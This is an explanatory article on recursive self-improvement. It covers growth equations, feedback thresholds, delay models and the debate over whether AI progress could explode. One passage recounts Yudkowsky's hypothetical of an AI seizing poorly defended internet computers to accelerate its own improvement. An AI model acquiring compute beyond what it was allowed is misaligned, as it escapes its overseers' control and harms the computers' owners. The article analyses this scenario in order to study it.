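# Recursive self-improvement: whether gains in the ability to improve compound, and what firms, people and technology show

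## What does it mean to get better at getting better?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements raise its ability to make further improvements to itself. The phrase is used mostly in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), where it refers to AI systems that help build better ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with making it popular in the 2000s. The process can also happen without AI. A firm can get better at reorganising itself, a student can learn how to study, and engineers design new computer chips on machines that run on older ones. In each case, a gain today may make the next gain easier to reach. People dispute whether this effect is strong enough to make progress speed up, and for how long.

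Suppose a furniture workshop makes 100 chairs a month. Most of the staff saw, glue and sand. Two others make tools, such as a jig that holds a chair leg at the right angle, so that every later chair takes a little less time. Another person improves how the workshop develops its tools. She records which jigs failed and why, and sets up a bench where the toolmakers can try a new one in a day instead of a week. She doesn't make chairs or jigs herself, but from then on the toolmakers can produce good jigs faster.

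Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who pioneered interactive computing, labelled these kinds of work A, B and C in *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2003). A is whatever the organisation exists to do, B improves its ability to do A, and C improves its ability to do B. Engelbart expected a dollar spent on B to earn more than a dollar spent on A until B's marginal returns fell off. He saw C as the way past that limit, because a gain in C multiplies what B achieves, which multiplies what A achieves. He called this "a kind of compound return on investment in innovation", and his own research team tried to put the idea into practice.

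C work also can't follow a design chosen in advance, as the installation of new inventory software can. Engelbart therefore wanted several groups to try different approaches at once and keep telling each other what they were learning. In most organisations, C activity is "barely a blip on the radar", according to *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*, a guide from the institute that carries on Engelbart's work.

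The process becomes recursive only when gains feed back to the level where improvement starts, for example, when the test bench helps the woman who works at it build a better one. Without that feedback, if she does the same amount of C work every year, the toolmakers' pace rises by equal steps and the output of chairs grows roughly with the square of the time that has passed. Output then grows by more each year, but the percentage growth eventually slows. The institute's guide allows for the feedback, since it includes improving C itself in C's job.

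### Four kinds of growth

In everyday speech, "exponential" describes anything that grows fast, which hides differences that matter here. Steady accumulation adds the same amount each year. If the workshop's monthly capacity grows by ten chairs every year, it takes ten years to go from 100 chairs a month to 200, and another twenty to reach 400. Ordinary compounding adds the same percentage each year. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) gives the usual example of bacteria in ideal conditions, which keep doubling at the same interval of a few hours.

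Growth accelerates when the percentage itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. And in some equations the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many of them fit in before a particular date, which amounts to growth without limit in finite time. Some invented figures make the contrast plain:

| Kind of growth | First four doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings | Time for a hundred doublings |
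|---|---|---|---|
| Steady accumulation | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 10,230 years | about 10³¹ years |
| Compounding at a constant rate (about 7 percent a year) | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| Accelerating growth | 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 | 29 years | 52 years |
| Growth without limit in finite time | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | just under 20 years | just under 20 years |

The first two doublings take 10 years and then 5 under both accelerating growth and growth without limit, so they can't show which one is happening. Under accelerating growth, the next doublings take 3.3 years, 2.5 years and so on. The total time eventually passes any number of years, so the workshop's number of chairs is finite on every date. Under growth without limit, the next doublings take 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. The total never passes 20 years, so the equation gives an infinite number of chairs in year 20.

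World population once seemed to follow an equation of that last kind. The doubling that ended at one billion people in 1805 took more than three centuries, as Hart recounts, and the next took 121 years. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates. The idea behind it was a feedback loop: more people meant more ingenuity, which could support more people. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works through what the curve implied. The doubling time, about 30 years in 1960, was to shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by the end of 2025, and the total would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. (The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave an error of five and a half years either way.)

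*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the curve stayed fairly close to the actual world population until about 1993. The growth rate had been falling since its peak in the 1960s, as people chose to have fewer children, which the equation left out. The population took 48 years to double from two to four billion and another 48 to double from four to eight, after which growth kept slowing. If an equation reaches infinity on some date, it must stop describing the world by then, but the infinity doesn't show how much earlier the equation will fail, or why.

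### Feedback, elasticity and acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists who set out to clarify the vocabulary of this subject, define a feedback loop as an arrangement in which a system's output today becomes an input to its output tomorrow. They add that most technologies arguably qualify. Smiths use hammers to make hammers, for example, and a workshop can spend its earnings on better steel. If recursive self-improvement meant only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, the economists note, it would apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Finding a feedback loop in AI research therefore settles very little, and the useful question is how strong the loop is.

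Economists measure that kind of strength with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another while other things stay fixed. Suppose the workshop's tools get 1 percent better and, with the same staff, the improvement that the toolmakers add in a year rises by 0.4 percent. The elasticity is then 0.4. Better tools do help to make better tools, but the yearly addition has grown by a smaller percentage than the stock of tools it adds to. It is now a smaller fraction of that stock, so the percentage growth rate falls. The growth rate would have stayed the same if the addition had risen by exactly 1 percent, and would have gone up if it had risen by more.

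That last case is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising although outside inputs stay fixed. In AI, those inputs are mainly staff and computing hardware. The definition requires fixed inputs because adding inputs can also speed up growth. A workshop that doubles its headcount every year may grow faster and faster, but the acceleration comes from the hiring and stops when the hiring stops.

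An intelligence explosion is a stronger notion still. People often use the term loosely to mean very fast growth in machine intelligence, driven by machines improving machines. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical extreme where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. By their definition, an AI boom that sustained itself for five years and then levelled off would be self-sustaining acceleration while it lasted, but not an explosion. A great deal could happen in those five years, and the economists think even such a temporary spurt would be notable.

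Faster progress alone is poor evidence that a system is getting better at getting better. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Peter Sunehag (2026) of Google DeepMind proposes a more demanding test. Each system must help build a successor that needs less work for an improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources, and this must continue over a line of successors. Progress can fail this test and still speed up if total effort grows faster than the effort each advance requires. Sunehag gives the examples of writing, printing and digital networks, which let more people build on shared results. Conversely, a loop that has only just become strong enough to amplify its own gains may look like ordinary growth for a while.

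### What makes a loop tight

Feedback loops with the same general shape can behave quite differently, depending on how tight they are. A loop is tight when a gain feeds back strongly and quickly, with little dependence on outside inputs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Mikhail Burtsev, 2026) gives the most careful account of what to measure, using a mathematical model of AI research.

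The first question is how much of a gain feeds back into making further gains. A jig that speeds up chair-making but is no use for making jigs contributes almost nothing directly, while a sharper chisel contributes something because toolmakers also use chisels. Burtsev splits this quantity in two. The "recursive gain" is how much an increase in research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, and "operational closure" is the share of that potential that remains after testing, integration and use. If toolmakers sketch twenty jigs a week but have time to test only three, most of the potential is lost. The actual feedback is the product of the two, so a 10 percent potential gain with half of it realized gives 5 percent.

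Gains also take time to feed back into further improvement. A better method of teaching teachers may take a generation to lead to further improvements in teacher training, while a better compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) can compile its own next version the same afternoon. For AI, Burtsev takes half a year as a plausible delay between a gain in capability and its effect on later research. In the model, adding staff and hardware speeds up an already self-amplifying loop, but only up to a limit set by this delay. Beyond that, only a shorter cycle helps.

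The remaining property is how much of the process lies inside the loop. The workshop buys its timber, steel and electricity from suppliers whose methods it does nothing to improve, so better jigs don't make the steel arrive any sooner. This property is easy to confuse with operational closure, which Burtsev explicitly distinguishes from autonomy. A research group full of people can pass on nearly all of its AI systems' useful contributions if the staff check and merge them efficiently, while a fully automatic group can lose most of them if its outputs keep failing their tests.

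What counts as inside also depends on where one draws the boundary. The workshop depends on an outside steelmaker, but the town as a whole includes the steelmaker and so depends less on what is outside it. Burtsev finds that several research organisations whose loops are each too weak to amplify their own gains can form a network that does, if enough of their improvements pass from one to another. A conclusion about one laboratory may therefore not hold for the industry.

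### Automation and acceleration

Forecasts of AI depend heavily on these quantities. Burtsev ran one model of AI progress several times, changing only the recursive gain. Without feedback, AI in the model took 72 years to get from broad competence at economically or scientifically relevant tasks to performance far beyond that. With the strongest feedback Burtsev tried, it took less than half a year. The runs show why two people can agree about today's AI but disagree by decades about how soon it will advance that far. They are illustrations rather than predictions, since nobody has measured the gain directly and Burtsev chose values that would show different behaviour.

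Cunningham and colleagues expect that a very rapid advance would give labour markets and public institutions less time to adjust, give engineers less time to put safeguards in place, and could open wide gaps in power between firms or states that had been closely matched. AI companies have begun to discuss the possibility openly. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic planned to take the subject to lawmakers, and that OpenAI had described it in December 2025 as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

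Discussions of recursive self-improvement often confuse full automation of AI development with self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement in terms of automation, as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues complain that people have treated full automation as enough to bring about acceleration. They cite the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 expected an intelligence explosion to follow "unquestionably" once machines could design better machines.

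Suppose machines took over every job in the workshop, including the one at the test bench, and worked through the night. Progress would jump, perhaps to three times its old pace. Whether the pace then kept rising would depend on the elasticity. If each better jig made the next one much harder to find, progress would slow down again, even with every job automated.

Progress could also accelerate without full automation. In one future that Anthropic describes, people still choose research directions and judge results while efficiency gains compound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says recursive improvement can involve people, AI agents, automated tests and computing hardware together. It warns that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that the process is sustained.

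Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automation from what they call automatability. Research is automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Firms might keep employing people long after that, because new methods spread slowly or regulators require it.

The two claims therefore need different evidence. Researchers can measure automation by the share of code that AI writes or of experiments that it runs. To detect acceleration, they have to work out how much each gain in AI's research ability adds to the next over several generations of systems, and separate that from the effect of extra staff and hardware.

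## How strong must the loop be before progress accelerates?

Suppose a new jig raises the furniture workshop's output by 10 percentage points. That gain helps the toolmakers achieve another, k times as large, and each later gain leads to the next in the same way. If k is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20 points. If k is 0.9, the total approaches 100 points. For k below 1, the limit is the first gain divided by 1 − k. If k is 1, every round adds another 10 points, and if k is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

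A loop with a k of 0.9 eventually produces ten times its first gain, although each round adds less than the one before. Early on, it looks much like a loop whose gains grow. If the first round adds 10 points, the total after three rounds is 27 points with a k of 0.9 and 33 with a k of 1.1. Small errors in k matter a great deal near 1, since going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the limit on the total gain from 100 points to 1,000.

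The chain takes k as given, but k depends on how much extra research a gain makes possible and how much harder the next gain is to find. Economists have an equation that separates these two effects.

### The research equation

Many economic models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would have a permanently higher growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. In the notation that writers on AI now use, and leaving out a constant that only sets the units, its central equation is:

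dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the current level of the technology, for example how good the workshop's tools are. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much that level improves per year, and E is the research effort that goes into improving it.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more improvement results when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many toolmakers produce twice as much improvement in a year. If it is 0.75, they produce about 1.68 times as much, because some of them try the same idea or spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

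The exponent β (beta) describes how the technology's current level affects further improvement. Better tools help the toolmakers, but the easiest improvements have already been made, which economists call fishing out. The power 1 − β is the net effect. If β is 0, doubling the quality of the tools doubles the yearly improvement, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. If β is 0.5, the yearly improvement rises only 1.41 times. If β is 1, it doesn't rise, and above 1 it shrinks. In the earlier workshop example, tools that were 1 percent better raised the yearly improvement by 0.4 percent, so β was 0.6.

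Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ / A^β. More effort raises this rate, but if β is above zero, a higher level of technology lowers it, so growth slows when the number of researchers is fixed. Growth can hold steady only if effort keeps growing, in which case the technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. Jones therefore concluded that long-run growth depends on factors usually set outside the model, such as population growth.

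The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.5, so a research workforce that doubles every ten years produces three doublings of the technology in twenty. Cunningham and colleagues show that when growth is steady, researchers can estimate the ratio without knowing λ and β separately, by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort.

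### Closing the loop

In the equation so far, effort comes from outside. The loop closes when the technology supplies its own researchers. Suppose machines do all the toolmaking, and every 1 percent improvement in their design lets the workshop run 1 percent more of them on the same electricity. Similarly, if AI software becomes twice as efficient, so that it needs half the computing for the same task, the same hardware can run twice as many automated researchers.

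Effort is now proportional to the level of the technology, so A can take the place of E, with a constant c to absorb the units:

dA/dt = c × A^λ × A^(1−β) = c × A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is then c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the technology improves, with no outside help. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive this condition, written as λ/β > 1, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* It means that doubling research effort must more than double the level of technology. The better technology then more than doubles research effort, so the next round begins with a larger proportional increase in effort than the last.

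The condition assumes that effort rises in step with the level. This is natural when advances make AI researchers more numerous, but Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable in the important case where advances make them more capable. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. It could be fewer than the model supposes, or far more if no number of mediocre researchers can do the work of a brilliant one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models which measure A by computational efficiency describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence.

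Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on how it is measured, so a threshold for acceleration means little unless the measure is specified. Chess programs have improved along roughly a straight line in Elo points, the usual rating scale. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, as Ord explains, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period.

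### Three cases

The ratio λ/β determines whether a loop is above the threshold, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly its doublings shorten. Each doubling of the technology multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 1/2^(λ−β) times as long. The figures below assume that the first doubling takes ten years and that λ is 0.75.

| β | λ − β | First four doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings | Time for a hundred doublings |
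|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 10, 8.4, 7.1, 5.9 | 52 years | just under 63 years |
| 0.75 | 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 | −0.25 | 10, 11.9, 14.1, 16.8 | 246 years | about 1.8 billion years |

In the first row, each doubling takes about 0.84 times as long as the one before. The formula for the chain of gains applies again, this time to years. One divided by 1 − 0.84 is about 6.3, so the infinite series of doublings takes about 6.3 times as long as the first doubling. The equation therefore gives infinite growth within 63 years. The acceleration here is fairly mild, but any positive λ − β in an equation of this form gives infinite growth in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes growth will actually become infinite.

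In the second row, the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so the doubling time stays constant. Economists call this case a knife-edge because it requires an exact match between two quantities that have no obvious reason to match.

The last row is below the threshold. Each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, so growth slows but doesn't stop. The technology improves by about 7.6 percent a year at the start, 2.6 percent after a century and 0.4 percent after a thousand years. By then it has reached more than 150,000 times its starting level.

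When k is constant and below 1, the chain's total has a limit. In the last row of the table, however, the ratio of each year's percentage gain to the previous year's rises from about 0.98 to 0.99 within a century and keeps approaching 1, because the automated researchers go on working and each improvement adds to their number. If the ratio had stayed at its starting value, the technology would have levelled off at roughly 60 times its initial level.

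However, the equation is partly why growth never stops. It uses a power of A, which lets research get harder without ever becoming impossible. Ord notes that slightly more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling, and a real technology may well have one. For example, a chip's electricity use can't fall below zero.

A loop below the threshold can also make a large practical difference. In one of Burtsev's model runs, feedback was too weak to amplify itself at any point, but AI still reached broad competence about 2.7 years sooner than without feedback, and a much higher level of performance about 22 years sooner. The benefit was greater for the later milestone because the feedback had more time to accumulate.

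### Strong and weak links

The loop so far has two links, from technology to effort and from effort to improvement. Real loops have more, and a gain has to pass through all of them. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1 percent gain in one quantity raises a second by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent gain in the second raises a third by 0.5 percent, then a 1 percent gain in the first raises the third by only 0.25 percent.

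In the workshop, suppose 1 percent better tools let the toolmakers build 1 percent more prototypes. A 1 percent increase in prototypes leads to 0.9 percent more tested designs, and a 1 percent increase in tested designs raises the yearly improvement in tools by 0.8 percent. The strength of this loop is 1 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

The level of the technology also affects the next improvement directly, through the power 1 − β, and this has to be added. If β is 0.5, the direct effect is 0.5 and the total is 1.22. Since the total is above 1, progress accelerates. (The threshold of the research equation is the same rule with fewer links. The direct effect is 1 − β, the loop contributes λ, and the sum is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.)

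Now suppose that testing becomes the bottleneck, perhaps because the only test bench is always busy. Prototypes still pile up, but 1 percent more of them now leads to only 0.3 percent more tested designs. The strength of the loop falls to 0.24 and the total to 0.74, so growth slows even though the toolmakers design and build as well as before. Even if they doubled the strength of the first link, so that the same improvement in tools raised the number of prototypes by twice the percentage it did before, the total would reach only 0.98.

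The strengths of separate loops add together, so a second loop can make up for a weak first one. For example, better tools may also bring in money that the owner immediately spends on more toolmakers. If this second loop has a strength of 0.3, it raises the total from 0.74 to 1.04, just above the threshold. The calculation is more complicated when the money goes into things that accumulate, such as machines or computing hardware, or when several industries improve one another.

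An impressive result at one link is therefore weak evidence about the loop. For example, a company may report that AI lets its engineers write several times as much code, but this measures only one link, and it measures a level rather than an elasticity.

### Delay

The research equation assumes that every gain feeds back immediately. Burtsev's model includes the delay. Its version of k is the feedback that remains after testing and integration, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. An extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next if this ratio is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

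A slow loop has the same threshold as a fast one, because the length of the delay doesn't appear in that calculation. But the delay limits how fast the gains can grow. If each cycle multiplies an extra gain by 1.1 and takes half a year, the gain can grow by at most 21 percent a year, because only two cycles fit into a year.

With one set of invented values in Burtsev's equation, the extra gain grows by about 7 percent a year. Doing research ten times as fast raises this to 17 percent, and doing it a thousand times as fast still leaves it below 21 percent. Shortening the cycle to three months raises the upper limit on this growth to 46 percent.

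Ord also finds that a loop with a fixed delay cannot reach infinity in finite time, however strong it is. Suppose the yearly improvement equals the square of the current level, starting from a level of 1. If gains feed back continuously, the level becomes infinite after one year. If they feed back only once a year, the level goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. It stays finite at any given date because only a finite number of steps have occurred by then, and each adds a finite amount.

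To reach infinity, the length of each cycle would have to shrink towards zero. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers speeding up the computers they run on. Suppose they need two years to double the computers' speed. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. This requires every part of the work to speed up, including building factories and getting test results.

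The cycles also have to shrink quickly enough. If successive cycles last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, the level stays finite on every date, as in the earlier example of accelerating growth.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. Redesigning the software around an AI model can take seconds, but it affects only a small part of what makes the next model better. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips takes decades.

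This suggests that an intelligence explosion could go through four stages, a course Ord considers plausible. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over the work, the improvement cycles get shorter and growth accelerates, even if each cycle brings the same percentage gain. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, growth settles at a new, much higher steady rate. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches some ceiling.

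A one-time jump in the speed of research could cause trouble even if progress did not accelerate further. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Why a spurt can end

The worked cases kept λ and β fixed, so a loop that started above the threshold stayed there. We have no good reason to expect this in reality. Cunningham and colleagues use "growth spurt" for a loop that starts above the threshold and later falls below it, and they describe two ways this can happen.

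AI improves some parts of the work and not others. Suppose that training an AI model takes two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can only make the second step more efficient. At first, a 1 percent improvement in that step makes the whole process 0.5 percent more efficient. Suppose also that the remaining links multiply to 4 and that there is no direct effect to add. The strength of the loop is then 0.5 × 4 = 2, and progress accelerates.

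Once the second step is ten times as efficient, it uses only an eleventh of the computing the process still needs. A further 1 percent improvement in it makes the whole process just 0.09 percent more efficient, and the strength of the loop drops to 0.36. AI is as good as ever at improving the second step, but the first now uses nearly all of the computing. Progress will stay slow unless AI learns to improve the first step too.

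The other way is that part of the work has little room for improvement. Software that already gets half of the theoretical maximum out of a chip can at most double its performance. Other kinds of efficiency have improved by factors of thousands, so how long a spurt lasts depends on which kind AI is working on.

In Burtsev's model, spurts end because research gets harder as capability approaches the limit of what current methods allow. Even a short spurt can give AI a lasting lead over where it would be without feedback. In one run, the loop's strength rose only slightly above the threshold and fell back below it well before AI reached broad competence, but AI still got there after about 13 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. A new scientific idea can also raise the limit and start another spurt, so progress might come in several spurts with slower periods between them.

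All this makes it hard to tell from current data how a loop will develop. An elasticity above 1 shows that progress is accelerating now, but Ord stresses that whether growth eventually explodes depends on the whole path ahead. Ord would therefore also look at how the elasticity has been changing and how much shorter the development cycle can get. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their cycles take.

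## Why do some theorists expect an intelligence explosion?

For most of the idea's history, nobody could measure how strongly improvements in AI speed up further AI research. Those who expected an explosion argued from what was known about machines, brains and past inventions, and their critics used much the same evidence.

### Machines that design machines

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made the argument for an intelligence explosion in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

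The argument depends heavily on defining the machine as one that beats every person at everything. Such a machine must beat every person at designing machines, but no single person designs a computer. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, based an objection on this in a 2017 essay. He argued that people think with books, mathematics, computers and each other's results, and that it will take a whole civilisation to build a superhuman AI. In his view, that AI could no more build its successor alone than one person could.

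In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky pointed out that human players had built up their knowledge of the board game Go over generations, and that the program AlphaGo Zero overtook all of it in three days by playing against itself. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum, as evidence that many brains connected by slow speech may not add up to much.

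So one system can outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation, at least in Go. Yudkowsky challenged critics to explain why designing AI should be different. One possible answer is that ideas for improving AI are harder to test. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly, whereas testing a new way to train an AI model may take weeks and a great deal of hardware.

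### How much better is the next machine?

Good's argument leads to a series of ever better machines, but it does not establish how large each gain is. If each gain is half the one before, as in the workshop's chain with a k of 0.5, the total improvement stays below a fixed limit however long the series runs.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI will reach the human level, then pass it, and that machines above the human level will go on to build machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last step depends on his "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer could design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself.

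At 10 percent per generation, intelligence doubles about every seven generations and grows a thousandfold in 73. That thousandfold gain takes 73 years if each generation takes a year, but less than a year and a half if each takes a week. The thesis by itself therefore implies a constant growth rate, which would rise only if the generations got shorter or the steps got larger. Chalmers expected larger steps. He wrote that even among people, a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, seemed to determine whether anyone designed a computer at all.

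Thorstad (2022) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind such arguments are implausible. Turing worked at the start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Critics can accept that returns were high then and still doubt that they will stay high through many generations of machines. Thorstad adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

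The second point is less damaging, since Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone. But the first is hard to answer with a single example. Chalmers allowed that the gains might halve from one generation to the next, as in the series above, and we can't tell from Turing's success whether they will.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, divided the problem into two quantities in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Thorstad gives the formula:

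Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

Suppose the system does all its own design work, so that doubling its intelligence doubles its optimisation power. If recalcitrance is constant, the system then gains twice as many units of intelligence a year but needs twice as many for its next doubling. Each doubling therefore takes the same time, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead halves whenever intelligence doubles, the system gains four times as many units a year and still needs only twice as many. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so intelligence grows without limit in finite time.

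In Bostrom's example, a system's capability doubles every 18 months under constant outside effort. Once the system also contributes to its own design, its capability doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit a case where the system's effort initially equals the outside effort. The second doubling would then take about 4.7 months and the third about 2.7.

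He expected recalcitrance to fall like this because of Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, combined with advances in software. If a constant effort keeps producing the same percentage growth, each additional unit must take less effort than the last. This corresponds to a β of 0 in the research equation, with no fishing out.

Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant. Economists found that by 2014 it took 18 times as much research to keep chips doubling at the usual pace as it had in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising, but this depends on measuring effort per doubling. Over the same 43 years, a doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 160,000. The technology doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled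 about four times, which gives returns to research of about 5, above the threshold of 1. If transistors did the research, and did more of it in proportion to their number, these figures would favour an explosion.

Thorstad has a stronger case when he doubts that gains in hardware would bring matching gains in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains on the usual measures. Some of these measures, such as Elo points, are logarithmic, so the result is less discouraging than it sounds. The dispute then depends on how much useful research a gain in computing power makes possible, which Moore's law doesn't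 measure.

Thorstad also has two objections to rapid growth in general, one of which is that ideas get harder to find. Drug companies, for instance, won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the research equation already includes this effect.

The other objection is that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, as the busy test bench did in the workshop. Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, replied that intelligent agents look for ways around their bottlenecks, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when it ran short of some medieval resource. He also thought people underestimate how much can happen before a bottleneck limits progress. He guessed that if researchers thought a thousand times as fast but had to wait for their computers, progress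 in AI might still be 50 times as fast. That number isn't based on data, but even a fraction of it would be a very large jump.

### Folding the chain back on itself

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI becoming far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours.

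His argument begins with a chain of causes. Natural selection produced human brains. People used their brains to develop science, used science to learn about gravity, and used that knowledge to design bridges. Yudkowsky divided the chain into five levels, each of which drives the next:

| Level | In human history | In a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive (what builds the thinker) | Natural selection | Programmers, and later the AI itself |
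| Cognitive (how the thinker works) | Brain circuitry | The AI's basic algorithms |
| Metaknowledge (how to find things out) | Science, mathematics | Methods of research |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | What it has learned |
| Object level (particular problems) | Designing a bridge | Any task, including redesigning itself |

Natural selection applied a roughly constant pressure for millions of years, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace. Brains have hardly changed in the last ten thousand years, but knowledge has grown exponentially or somewhat faster, because it helps people find more knowledge and feed more thinkers. Throughout this history, the things people designed, such as bridges, did not redesign the brains that produced them.

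Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem at the object level, the last level of the chain. But if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself. That changes the first level of the chain, and the AI can approach the next problem with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it, which turns steady accumulation into compounding. Mathematically, the change is from y = f(t), where output depends on time, to dy/dt = f(y), where the growth rate depends on the output so far. He didn't think an equation this simple could describe a real AI, but he argued that past trends are a poor guide once a new feedback loop starts.

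A self-improving AI connects several such processes in a loop, and Yudkowsky expected one of two results. The improvements might be too small to lead to further ones, so the process would stop almost at once, as it did with self-compiling compilers and an early program called EURISKO. Or each improvement might lead to larger ones, and the AI's abilities would grow very quickly. He thought anything in between was very unlikely, because it would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". He wrote that it would be odd if Moore's law kept its familiar pace once the improving computers were doing the research.

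He also described how an AI that was making little progress might cross the threshold. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more, and has ten thousand times the computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, it needs five years instead of fifty. Later improvements also run on the larger system, so each contributes more to the next.

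### Must it flatline or explode?

Yudkowsky is right that exactly steady growth needs an exact balance, with λ − β at zero. In the research equation, however, a loop just below that threshold keeps improving, and one just above it can take a long time to look like an explosion. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years. A thousandfold improvement then takes 139 years if λ − β is −0.1, 100 years if it is zero, and 75 years if it is 0.1. The last case does reach infinity in the equation, but only after 149 years. A fair range of values therefore gives growth at a pace people would recognise.

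The speed of the first doubling can matter more than which side of the threshold the loop is on. If the first doubling takes ten weeks instead of ten years, all three cases bring a thousandfold improvement in under three years. People living through that would surely call it an explosion, even in the case where growth is slowing. Yudkowsky's argument is partly about this kind of speed. He stressed that processors perform billions of steps per second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second.

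Growth can also fall between the two extremes because conditions change along the way, as in a temporary spurt. Ord questions the keyhole image for another reason. Exponential growth looks like an unlikely coincidence only if we assume that progress depends on some power of the current level and that the exponent could be any number. Other equations give growth that keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite, such as one for an AI workforce where each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

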